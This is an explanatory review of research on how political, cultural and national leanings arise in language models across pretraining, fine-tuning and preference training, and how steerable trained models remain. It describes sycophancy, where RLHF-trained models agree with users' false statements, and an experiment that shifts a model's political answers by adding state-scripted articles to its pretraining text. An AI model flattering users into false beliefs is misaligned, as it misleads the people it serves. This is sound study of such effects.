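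Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by much more in the post-training data. The data for the older Olmo 2 followed the same pattern, with nearly 12 left-leaning SFT examples for every right-leaning one. If anything, the sorting understates the imbalance, because when tested on news articles that people had labelled by hand, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

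The team also ran a check that did not rely on the models to classify slant. Among documents from news outlets with a known slant, 80–86% came from left-leaning outlets. This result is weakened by the list itself, since 74 of its 94 outlets were left-leaning.

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice quizzes, such as a call for free childcare for at least three days a week. They phrased each statement in 72 ways, including negated and reversed versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. Model scores range from −1 for always opposing a policy to 1 for always supporting it. They scored the documents on the same eight policy areas by subtracting the number that opposed a policy from the number that supported it, then dividing by the total.

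The Olmo 3 base model already had the same political leanings as its post-trained versions. Its stances were, for instance, in favour of a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and against restrictive migration policy. They were weaker than those of the post-trained versions, and on two of the eight policy areas they were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model's stances correlated with those in the data at 0.91 for the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes this match.

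The correlations support that conclusion less well than the directions do. Each is calculated from eight points, and nearly all of the SFT model's confidence interval (0.80 to 0.99) lies within the base model's (0.59 to 0.98). The pretraining datasets also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on nearly as well as its own. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the stances, so it would be the same if SFT had doubled every one of them.

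The post-training data may well have strengthened the political lean. The SFT documents were significantly more one-sided than the pretraining text on five of the eight policy areas, and the DPO documents were on three. The SFT dataset is about a thousandth the size of the main pretraining dataset, but the model is trained on it later and learns to imitate its answers. One common topic among the politically leaning SFT documents has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respect", so some of the lean may come from examples meant to teach good manners.

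### Changing the pretraining text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests experimentally whether state media in the pretraining data changes a model's answers, which counting documents cannot show. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, then gave it standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, were more favourable to the government than those of a version without the extra articles almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had no effect.

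Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra training answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

A lean from pretraining can therefore survive later training, at least when the later training is in another language. Real datasets also contain this kind of text. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages, to state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% for documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions. State media also make up a large share of web data in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

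The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a small amount of text can sway a large commercial model. The articles all came together at the end of pretraining, where they may influence the model more than if they were scattered among trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how closely their procedure resembles a company's.

### Imitation sets a stance early

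*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) argues that these leanings come from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions from the PRISM conversations, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" There were 50 questions on each of 11 topics, and each copy answered every question five times in free text. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

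The researchers fine-tuned the same base models separately on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains short tasks with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

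Both results reflect the examples in each dataset. Of the WildChat conversations related to the questions, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers.

Nobody assembled these datasets to teach political opinions, but the answers in them came from models that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. A lean that enters through SFT may therefore have begun in another company's preference training. This weakens the usual defence of RLHF, that most of the lean comes from imitation, because a model trained on an RLHF-trained assistant's answers can pick up that assistant's habits without a reward model of its own.

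### How little is "minimal"?

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that this caused "minimal to no value drift". They compared PPO, which is RLHF in the strict sense, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the other by a fixed margin. The table shows how the shares of supportive, neutral and opposed answers changed, in that order, after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers.

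| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Preference training moved stances less than SFT did, but not always by a "minimal" amount. PPO had little effect on abortion stances, whereas support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. The larger increase is about 70% of the 0.38 that the paper uses to show how strongly SFT sets a model's values.

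Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. This may be because raters dislike refusals, as the PRISM participants did. If so, preference training partly reversed a tendency to refuse that the models had learned from WildChat. The stance that replaced the neutral answers depended on the algorithm. On immigration and climate, PPO and SimPO turned them into support, while DPO turned most of them into opposition. All three algorithms were trained on the same preferences, so the raters' politics can't easily explain both shifts.

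### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the modest size of the changes to a low *value gap* in the preference data, meaning a small difference in stance between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Suppose both answers in a pair explain the arguments for and against bigger government, and raters prefer the one with the clearer layout. The model learns about layout from this pair, but not about government. If one answer argued for bigger government and the other for smaller, the raters' choice would carry a political signal.

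The gap is the distance between the two answers' probabilities of being supportive, neutral or opposed. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and about 1.41 if one answer fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both standard datasets, most pairs had a gap close to zero, and their answers differed in length, tone and style.

To test the effect of a wide gap in stance between preferred and rejected answers, the team had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and as rejected throughout the other. They then repeated the preference training on the Llama model that had been trained on WildChat.

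DPO now changed the model's stances substantially. On immigration, rewarding supportive answers raised their share by 0.53, and rewarding opposed answers raised theirs by 0.46. On abortion, the increases were 0.84 and 0.90, which is nearly complete control over the stance the model expresses. SimPO had a smaller effect on immigration, adding 0.15 to support and only 0.02 to opposition. PPO added nothing to support and 0.08 to opposition.

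The comparison between algorithms is less reliable than the result for DPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and report that PPO moved the models further when the penalty was weaker (a smaller β). But they ran DPO with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 20 times that of the other two methods, which could explain some of its larger effect. PPO was also much less stable in the models that had first been trained on Alpaca, where it raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. That figure may be wrong, because the paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen versions of these models, so at least one set must be a mistake.

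A low value gap does not guarantee that preference training will leave a model's opinions unchanged, because the measure ignores which side each gap favours. Small gaps that always favour the same side would add up, and a small β would magnify them, while large gaps that favour the left in one pair and the right in the next would mostly cancel out. To predict the effect, a developer would have to check whether the preferred answers lean one way on average. Outsiders cannot do this for the leading companies because their data is private.

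The gap may also explain a result about race. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi et al., 2025) tested whether preference training removes *covert* bias, which a model shows without anyone mentioning race. The test borrows a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. The model reads a tweet in African American English or its equivalent in Standard American English, followed by "He is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of various adjectives. For each adjective, they take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and average it over many tweets. An adjective twice as likely after the African American English version scores 0.69.

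Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using three methods: DPO, another method that doesn't use a separate reward model, and a form of reinforcement learning that does. None of them changed the model's covert bias about dialect much. Training for three times as long did not help, and neither did other preference datasets. The model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with the standard dialect. It also associated less prestigious jobs with African American English in most of the job tests where the tweets in the two dialects were not matched for meaning. Overt bias, measured by naming racial groups, changed more readily.

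Barnhart and colleagues conclude that covert biases come from pretraining and that SFT before preference training makes them more rigid. With SFT first, trait scores on matched tweets changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.18 without it. But their preference data provided little signal for changing these biases, since hardly any of it would have contrasted how two answers treat a speaker's dialect. They also updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, differed from its base model by associating nearly every trait with Standard American English. This suggests that post-training can change such associations, though the change hardly removed the bias.

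### National preferences after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, conclude that geopolitical bias arises after pretraining. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two from the United States, one from France and four from China. They gave each model descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one in which an air force shoots down a plane that has strayed across the border, and asked which country acted more justifiably or, in another version of the question, less justifiably.

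They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, then kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preference usually reversed when the question did. The scores are logarithms of odds, so zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the scores in English for the Chinese companies' models.

| Model | Company | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
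| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent count that as a move towards the maker's side, so by their count six of seven models moved as predicted, all except Yi. Seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly one time in eight. Mistral, made by a French company, also fits the pattern poorly. It rated France unfavourably in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when the researchers asked in French (+0.45).

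The evidence that post-training is the source therefore comes mostly from Qwen. Its chat version still clearly preferred China when told to be as neutral as possible, although its score on the "more justified" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. But when the researchers let the models write a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score dropped to +0.84 and its choices split almost evenly between China and the other countries, so a user who asks for an explanation might never notice the bias.

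Bladon and Bent note two further limits. The companies do not release enough detail to separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF, so the title's "humans" could be people who wrote example answers, compared answers or chose the data. They also cannot always tell whether post-training created a preference or made an existing one measurable.

### How the results fit together

The findings of Ceron and colleagues appear to contradict those of Bladon and Bent, partly because the two studies measured different things. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model's stances pointed in the same direction as the finished model's, while Bladon and Bent measured how strong a preference was. A base model that leans slightly towards bigger government and an assistant that leans heavily towards it would fit both findings. *Value Drifts* doesn't resolve the conflict, because Bhatia and colleagues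 deliberately left out pretraining and tracked only later changes.

A view on taxation, a preference for one country and an association with a dialect also need not all come from the same stage of training, because web text covers some subjects more than others. Web datasets contain many opinions about welfare and climate, and Ceron and colleagues found that these leaned the same way in every dataset they examined. Whether Indonesia or Canada was right to shoot down a plane comes up less often, so a base model may learn little about such questions from web text, and the developer's later training can then have more influence on its answers.

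Base models' leanings are also hard to measure. Bladon and Bent averaged over the order of the options, which can make a model that picks by position look balanced, as happened in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' census test. A base score near zero could therefore mean that the model has no preference or that its answers depended little on the question. The base version of Mistral put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Qwen's base version put more than 99% on them, which makes its score more trustworthy, though it could still have been choosing by position.

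Bladon and Bent's own figures show a slight effect of pretraining. All seven base models moved towards China when the questions were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. The shifts are small, and Mistral's means little, but they are in the direction that Waight and colleagues' experiment would predict. Qwen's base model shifted by only 0.13, whereas its base and chat versions differ by 3.06 in English.

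Most plausibly, pretraining supplies the opinions and associations, SFT largely determines which of them the assistant expresses and whether it takes sides at all, and preference training adjusts the result by an amount that depends on how the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs differ. This also fits the left lean of Fulay and colleagues' reward models, which were not trained on human preferences. But the evidence for this sequence comes from different models and questions, and no experiment has followed one opinion through all three stages.

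### What a decisive test would need

An experiment that separates the effects of web text from those of later training needs models whose training data are public and whose developers saved a copy after each stage. Such models now exist, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses Olmo 2, Olmo 3 (including its RL-Zero line) and Apertus for this reason. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows Olmo 2 further back, using copies saved during pretraining.

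Comparing copies of a model from different training stages would still not show which stage caused a leaning, because each stage builds on the last. Researchers could instead vary one stage's data at a time. They could prepare two versions each of the pretraining text, the SFT examples and the preference pairs, one favouring bigger government and one favouring smaller, then train a model on each of the eight combinations. The leanings would come from the web text if the finished models' answers followed it regardless of later training, and from RLHF if the answers followed the preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO results suggest that the answers might also depend on the combination, because rewarding the same stance had very different effects on different topics.

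The questions would have to work equally well on base models and assistants. Researchers could check this by giving a base model a known opinion and seeing whether the questions detect it. Without that check, a neutral score from a base model could mean either that it has no leaning or that the questions missed it. The researchers would also need to collect both free-text answers and forced choices, given how much Qwen's preference shrank when it could explain its answers.

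A model that has only become more agreeable will also seem to have changed its politics if the test questions hint at an opinion, as real users' questions often do. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that post-training made every open model tested more inclined to agree with a stance the user had stated. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1, the effect of the stated stance rose from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage. Asking each question with the opposite slant as well would expose this problem, and Ceron and colleagues partly did this by using reversed statements.

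Pretraining costs far more to repeat than the later stages of training, which helps explain why controlled experiments on opinions have mostly studied post-training. Waight and colleagues ruled out training many models from scratch on different mixtures of text because of the cost, and instead trained an existing model on additional text.

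## Can a trained model still argue from a view it was not trained to favour?

A model's leanings matter less, whatever their source, if a user can override them by asking. An assistant may suggest a meat recipe by default, as long as it switches once the user mentions being vegan. Likewise, a model with a narrow default view is not locked into that view if it can still write a good speech for a small-business owner in Texas. Most opinion surveys of models measure only the default view, so they cannot show whether a model is locked into it.

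### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether narrowing a model's default also damages its steerability. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, like whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite poles of one cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. The six dimensions covered come from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

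For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward one pole and another toward the opposite pole, which makes 12 runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama. They set aside all the questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, for testing.

A neutral prompt asked the model to answer as it normally would. A steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it "without exception", whatever the model would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction toward each pole. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

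Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of the test questions. After three passes through the SFT data, it was steerable on only 0.9%, and it chose the trained side by default on practically every question. Most of the loss came early, as steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 updates. Steerability was also about 1% on work and family, the topics left out of training, so the model had learned to favour one side of a value and not just particular answers.

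The DPO results show most clearly that a model can have a narrow default without being locked into it. The default collapsed almost completely at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% with β = 2 and fell below 25% with β = 0.05. Under RLHF, steerability on the multiple-choice questions also fell faster when β was smaller. The trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% with β = 0.2 to 69% with β = 0.05 and 92% with β = 0.001.

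The team also simulated disagreement among raters by flipping the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. With β = 0.001, the default was as one-sided as with unanimous raters, at 93%. Each question had only one label, so the training data contained no 75–25 split on any single question. The reward model learned which side was usually preferred and scored that side higher on almost all questions, including most of those with flipped labels. With 45% of the labels flipped, the trained side's share was 70%.

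### Can't or won't?

A model may fail to follow a steering instruction because it cannot identify which answer fits the requested view, or it may identify the answer and still not give it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the model the same principle and the same two answers, and asked only which answer matched the principle. Llama's score on this recognition test fell from 76% to 11% during SFT. Steering rarely worked where recognition failed. On a smaller set of questions, the model identified the matching answer but still did not give it.

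The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models further, on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. This suggests that a developer could keep a chosen default and still let users get arguments for the other side. Individual runs varied, however, and one kept its trained default on only 35% of questions. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice at a similar task.

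The trained models can probably still argue, to some extent, from a view they were not trained to favour. A recognition score of 11% is below chance, which suggests that the models kept picking their trained answer even when prompted for a different one. The free-text results, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna rated how far written answers followed the steering instruction, support this reading. A rating of 4 meant a balanced answer and 7 meant full agreement with the requested view. At a point in training when multiple-choice steerability was 0.7%, Llama's answers still averaged 4.89 when it was prompted to argue for the untrained side, so it almost certainly had some idea of what that side would say.

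Free-text steering did get worse, but later and by less. Llama's score for arguing the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 over SFT, while its score for the trained side stayed around 6.6. GPT-4.1 mini's score declined only at the last two checkpoints. In the RLHF runs, free-text steerability fell as training continued, but a smaller β did not make it worse. The final score was 4.31 with β = 0.1 and 5.38 with β = 0.001. The finding that weaker regularization increases lock-in therefore rests on the multiple-choice tests.

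A replication with Pew questions also complicates the link between recognition and steering. The researchers trained Llama toward the majority position of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, on political questions where those majorities disagree. Before training, Llama gave the liberal answer 82% of the time and was steerable on only 46% of questions. Training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%.

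The training was deliberately one-sided, and no example rewarded the model for taking a perspective assigned in the prompt. Commercial post-training includes many requests to play a role, write in someone else's voice or argue a case, which should help to preserve the ability to take other perspectives. The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause lock-in that extends to new topics, but it does not measure how much lock-in any released assistant has. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences between values of β may be noise.

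### Setting the shares in advance

Recognition training leaves a one-sided default in place. Stance-distribution matching, the same team's other proposal, changes the default by adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

The developer chooses q, the target share of answers for each view, and p is the share the model currently gives it. The weight λ sets how strictly the model must match the target. The new penalty depends only on how often each view appears, so the best model keeps RLHF's preferences among ways of expressing the same view.

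Suppose the starting model splits evenly between two views, the target is 50–50, and all answers expressing the same view earn the same reward. The odds of the favoured view are then exp(reward gap / (β + λ)). Without the new penalty (λ = 0), a 55–45 vote and β = 0.1 gave the majority view 88% of the answers. With λ = 1, its share is about 55%, and making β smaller hardly raises it, so the minority view no longer disappears when developers optimize harder for reward.

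The method depends on an AI judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, which picked out the questions on which the value mattered and rated the stance of each sampled answer from 1 to 7. An answer earned extra reward if its stance was rarer than the target and lost reward if it was more common.

Dierking and colleagues made two preliminary runs with a small Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one end of one dimension and set a target for another. In the first, the model's default probability of choosing competitive achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence between its answers on hierarchy and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Progress was slower partly because many questions involved both dimensions, so the reward and the target conflicted.

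The same judge guided the training and scored the results, so the gains may partly reflect the judge's tendencies. The method also matched the target across all the relevant questions combined, so a model could meet a 50–50 target by always favouring bigger government on health care and smaller government on taxes. The researchers did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

### How well do released models take the other side?

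Released models lose some steerability in post-training, though much less than the one-sided models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. They steered the models with examples, for instance by showing a model several of one person's survey answers and asking it to predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, which also included examples, it helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2, so the models had not simply become worse at using examples.

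Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly, as on individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, where it dropped by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The probabilities changed far more. Gemma's average loss on those answers rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which is equivalent to giving the person's real answer a probability of 2% instead of 22%. The tuned model's best guess was nearly as accurate as before, but the model gave little probability to other answers. Sorensen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base models on many such series of examples, and these versions usually matched the base models' accuracy. Since this is also a form of SFT, imitation does not have to damage steerability if the examples require adapting to different people.

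Most users steer a model with a request rather than a series of examples, and deployed models handle requests fairly well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts written from opposing political viewpoints, such as requests for two persuasive essays on the same subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

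| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. Anthropic used its own model to grade its own products, but GPT-5's even-handedness judgements matched the Claude grader's 92% of the time. A larger weakness is that the score compares the two responses with each other, so two equally weak essays would pass. Nobody asked conservatives or liberals whether they recognised their own case in the responses. Three of the developers' models, including Claude, also had system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), which can change the results noticeably.

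Even so, high scores suggest that feedback training does not always limit a model to one view. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to have traits set out in writing, one of which is to explain different perspectives instead of defending only liberal or conservative positions. This kind of training can therefore reward a model for presenting several sides, even though it can also entrench one.

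Results for Grok suggest that a model can argue both sides of an issue even when its default political positions are unusual. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated strongly on migration, crime and gender. Yet Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test. The two studies used different countries' issues and probably different versions of Grok.

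Some views are still harder to get from a model than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and found that they followed the "Left" half of one persona much more reliably than its "Authoritarian" half on social questions. Larger models also made better use of detailed persona descriptions, so some failures to play a role may come from limited ability rather than training toward another view.

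*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) steered models toward either government power or individual rights. Gemma 3 27B followed the steering consistently in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it in some languages. A developer might want a model to resist endorsing limits on human rights, but probably wouldn't want that resistance to depend on the language.

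### Agreeing with whoever is asking

The picture of a fixed worldview also has to account for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user seems to believe. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training can strengthen it. (Itai Shapira also worked on the steerability experiments with Dierking.)

When a user states something false, some of the starting model's answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. RLHF's exact solution multiplies the weight of every answer by exp(r/β), so the share of agreeing answers rises if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among them than among the corrections. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.20 points higher than corrections, and β = 0.1, agreement rises to 65%. If the model starts at 1%, agreement rises to about 7%, so confidence in the facts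 gives some protection.

When optimization is weak, comparing the average rewards for agreeing answers and corrections is enough to predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Strong optimization can raise sycophancy even if corrections score better on average, because a few agreeing answers may have exceptionally high rewards.

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias towards agreement should be worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, as PRISM participants did. Letting people rate their own conversations records a wider range of values, but it may also train a reward model to favour answers that agree with the person asking.

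To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user object to a first answer and ask "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The correct answers scored higher on the rest, so reward models do not always favour agreement.

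The reward gap also predicted the effect of optimization. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made the output more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and more accurate on the others. A model trained by RLHF was more sycophantic than the SFT version it came from.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop RLHF from increasing agreement with false statements, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of agreeing answers. In the 20% example, subtracting 0.20 points keeps agreement at 20%. They have not tested this minimal correction, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. It also helps less with opinions, because a preference for smaller government, for example, is not a mistake to correct.

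### How one reward can produce both effects

A single reward can produce both sycophancy and a narrow default, though they look like opposites, because it scores an answer together with its prompt. Suppose the case for bigger government scores 0.20 points higher than the opposing case because a majority of raters prefer it, and any answer that matches the user's stated opinion earns another 0.40. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

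| What the user has said | Answers for bigger government |
|---|---|
| Nothing about their own view | 88% |
| They prefer bigger government | 99.8% |
| They prefer smaller government | 12% |

A researcher who asks only neutral questions would conclude that this model has a fixed worldview, but the model would mostly agree with a user who mentions an opinion first. Each would see only part of the model's behaviour. Because the bonus for agreeing with the user favours neither side of the debate, adding raters with different politics would not necessarily remove it.

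Sycophancy is evidence that a model can still express other views, but it is a poor substitute for steerability. Suppose a student who favours bigger government asks for the best case against it, to prepare for a debate. A steerable model would write the strongest case it could, while a sycophantic one might weaken the case to suit her, because it was rewarded in training for matching a user's opinion rather than following the request.

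ChatGPT shows signs of a similar but small drift in ordinary use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, Princeton University, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the 2026 midterms. ChatGPT answered the same election questions through each user's account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The audit compared memory settings, not stages of training, so it does not show whether RLHF is responsible. ChatGPT may simply have given more space to issues each user had discussed before.

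## When is a narrower range of views a fault?

The blog post *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* (2023) points out that a base model explains how to build a bomb as readily as how to make a soufflé. Developers train the model to stop giving the bomb instructions, and hardly anyone minds that loss of variety, though people do mind if the model stops giving arguments for smaller government. A diversity score could fall by the same amount in both cases, so someone has to judge which answers a model ought to keep.

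### The case for narrowing

One defence of narrowing is that it makes the model useful. A commenter under the blog post argues that a base model talks like an average of everyone who wrote its training text, and that ChatGPT is valuable because it talks like one particular person. The commenter says OpenAI could have picked a different point of view but "couldn't not choose" one. This argument justifies having some default, but it doesn't justify the one OpenAI picked, which the post describes as the outlook of a West Coast American liberal. The post says OpenAI could just as easily have chosen an outlook from the American right.

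Some of the lost variety is also error or abuse. On one set of programming problems, nearly all the variety that Olmo 3 lost consisted of wrong answers, which most people would be glad to lose. González Barman and colleagues want more diverse raters, but would still keep racist and sexist values out of the raters' instructions. They draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that one way to be objective is to take a balanced position across a spectrum of values, and that extreme positions may be left off the spectrum for good moral reasons. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum standard because many countries accept it, at least on paper, though they concede that its interpretation is disputed.

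The base model is not a neutral standard either. People who write online differ from everyone else in age, income, country and personality, and developers filter the text before training on it. Left-leaning documents also outnumber right-leaning ones in the pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Moving away from the base model could therefore bring an assistant closer to the public, although the trained models that Sorensen and colleagues tested had moved further from the public.

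The last argument is about false balance. If a user asks whether vaccines work, an answer that gives half its space to people who deny that they do will mislead the user. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model that gives equal weight to fringe claims can look more politically neutral but is less honest.

### The case for concern

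These arguments work best for answers that are false or abusive, and an argument for smaller government doesn't have to be either. Two people can agree on every fact about a welfare programme and still disagree about whether it is worth the taxes because they value security and liberty differently, so a model that drops one side has not corrected a mistake.

A narrow range of views is more serious because so many people use chatbots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* estimates that hundreds of millions of people use them each week, and that most get answers in a single authoritative voice. The paper is less concerned with open advocacy than with small choices, such as which facts an answer includes and what it assumes.

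Users can also mistake a model's default views for neutral ones. The same review cites evidence that users see chatbots as "neutral" or "objective", which would give them little reason to suspect a slant. But an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Both findings could be true if people notice a slant when asked to judge it but overlook it when they only want an answer. Hall's team also found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted, so at least part of the slant that users see may be easy to remove.

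Another question is who decides which views are extreme. As an example of potentially harmful output, OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT raters gave a sentence defending Stalin's "necessary precautions" against his enemies. That warning is reasonable if a user has asked for a history of the purges, but a student of Soviet propaganda might need that sentence. González Barman and colleagues argue that a uniform group, such as engineers in Silicon Valley, can only allow for perspectives its members can imagine. They propose that a diverse panel write the instructions and monitor how raters follow them. They admit that they have no simple way to choose the panel's members, who would still have to decide which views are extreme.

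*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes showing users several personas at once, each with a different perspective. This would at least make the disagreement visible. But researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic AI with automated scores or expert ratings, so there is little evidence yet about how such a display affects real users.

### Do harmlessness and honesty lean left?

Hagendorff argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that researchers who treat this bias as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

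On harmlessness, Hagendorff argues that developers train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and to counteract old prejudices, all of which are progressive causes. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of morality, which Hagendorff uses, liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and developers train models for harm and fairness. Hagendorff also cites studies in which left-led governments tended to have lower military spending, less inequality and better public health, so a person who wants to prevent harm would tend to prefer their policies.

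He also argues that an honest model, because it follows the best available evidence, will more often contradict the far right, where denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common.

The harmlessness argument depends on how developers interpret "harm". Opponents of abortion count harm to the fetus, and supporters of long prison sentences count harm to future victims. The small-business owner in Texas counts what taxes and regulations do to his livelihood. An instruction to avoid harm does not specify whose harm matters most. Hagendorff himself notes that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasize community, authority and sacredness, but that these values "are simply not considered" in current discussions of alignment. If the lean depends on leaving those values out, it isn't inevitable, because developers could include them.

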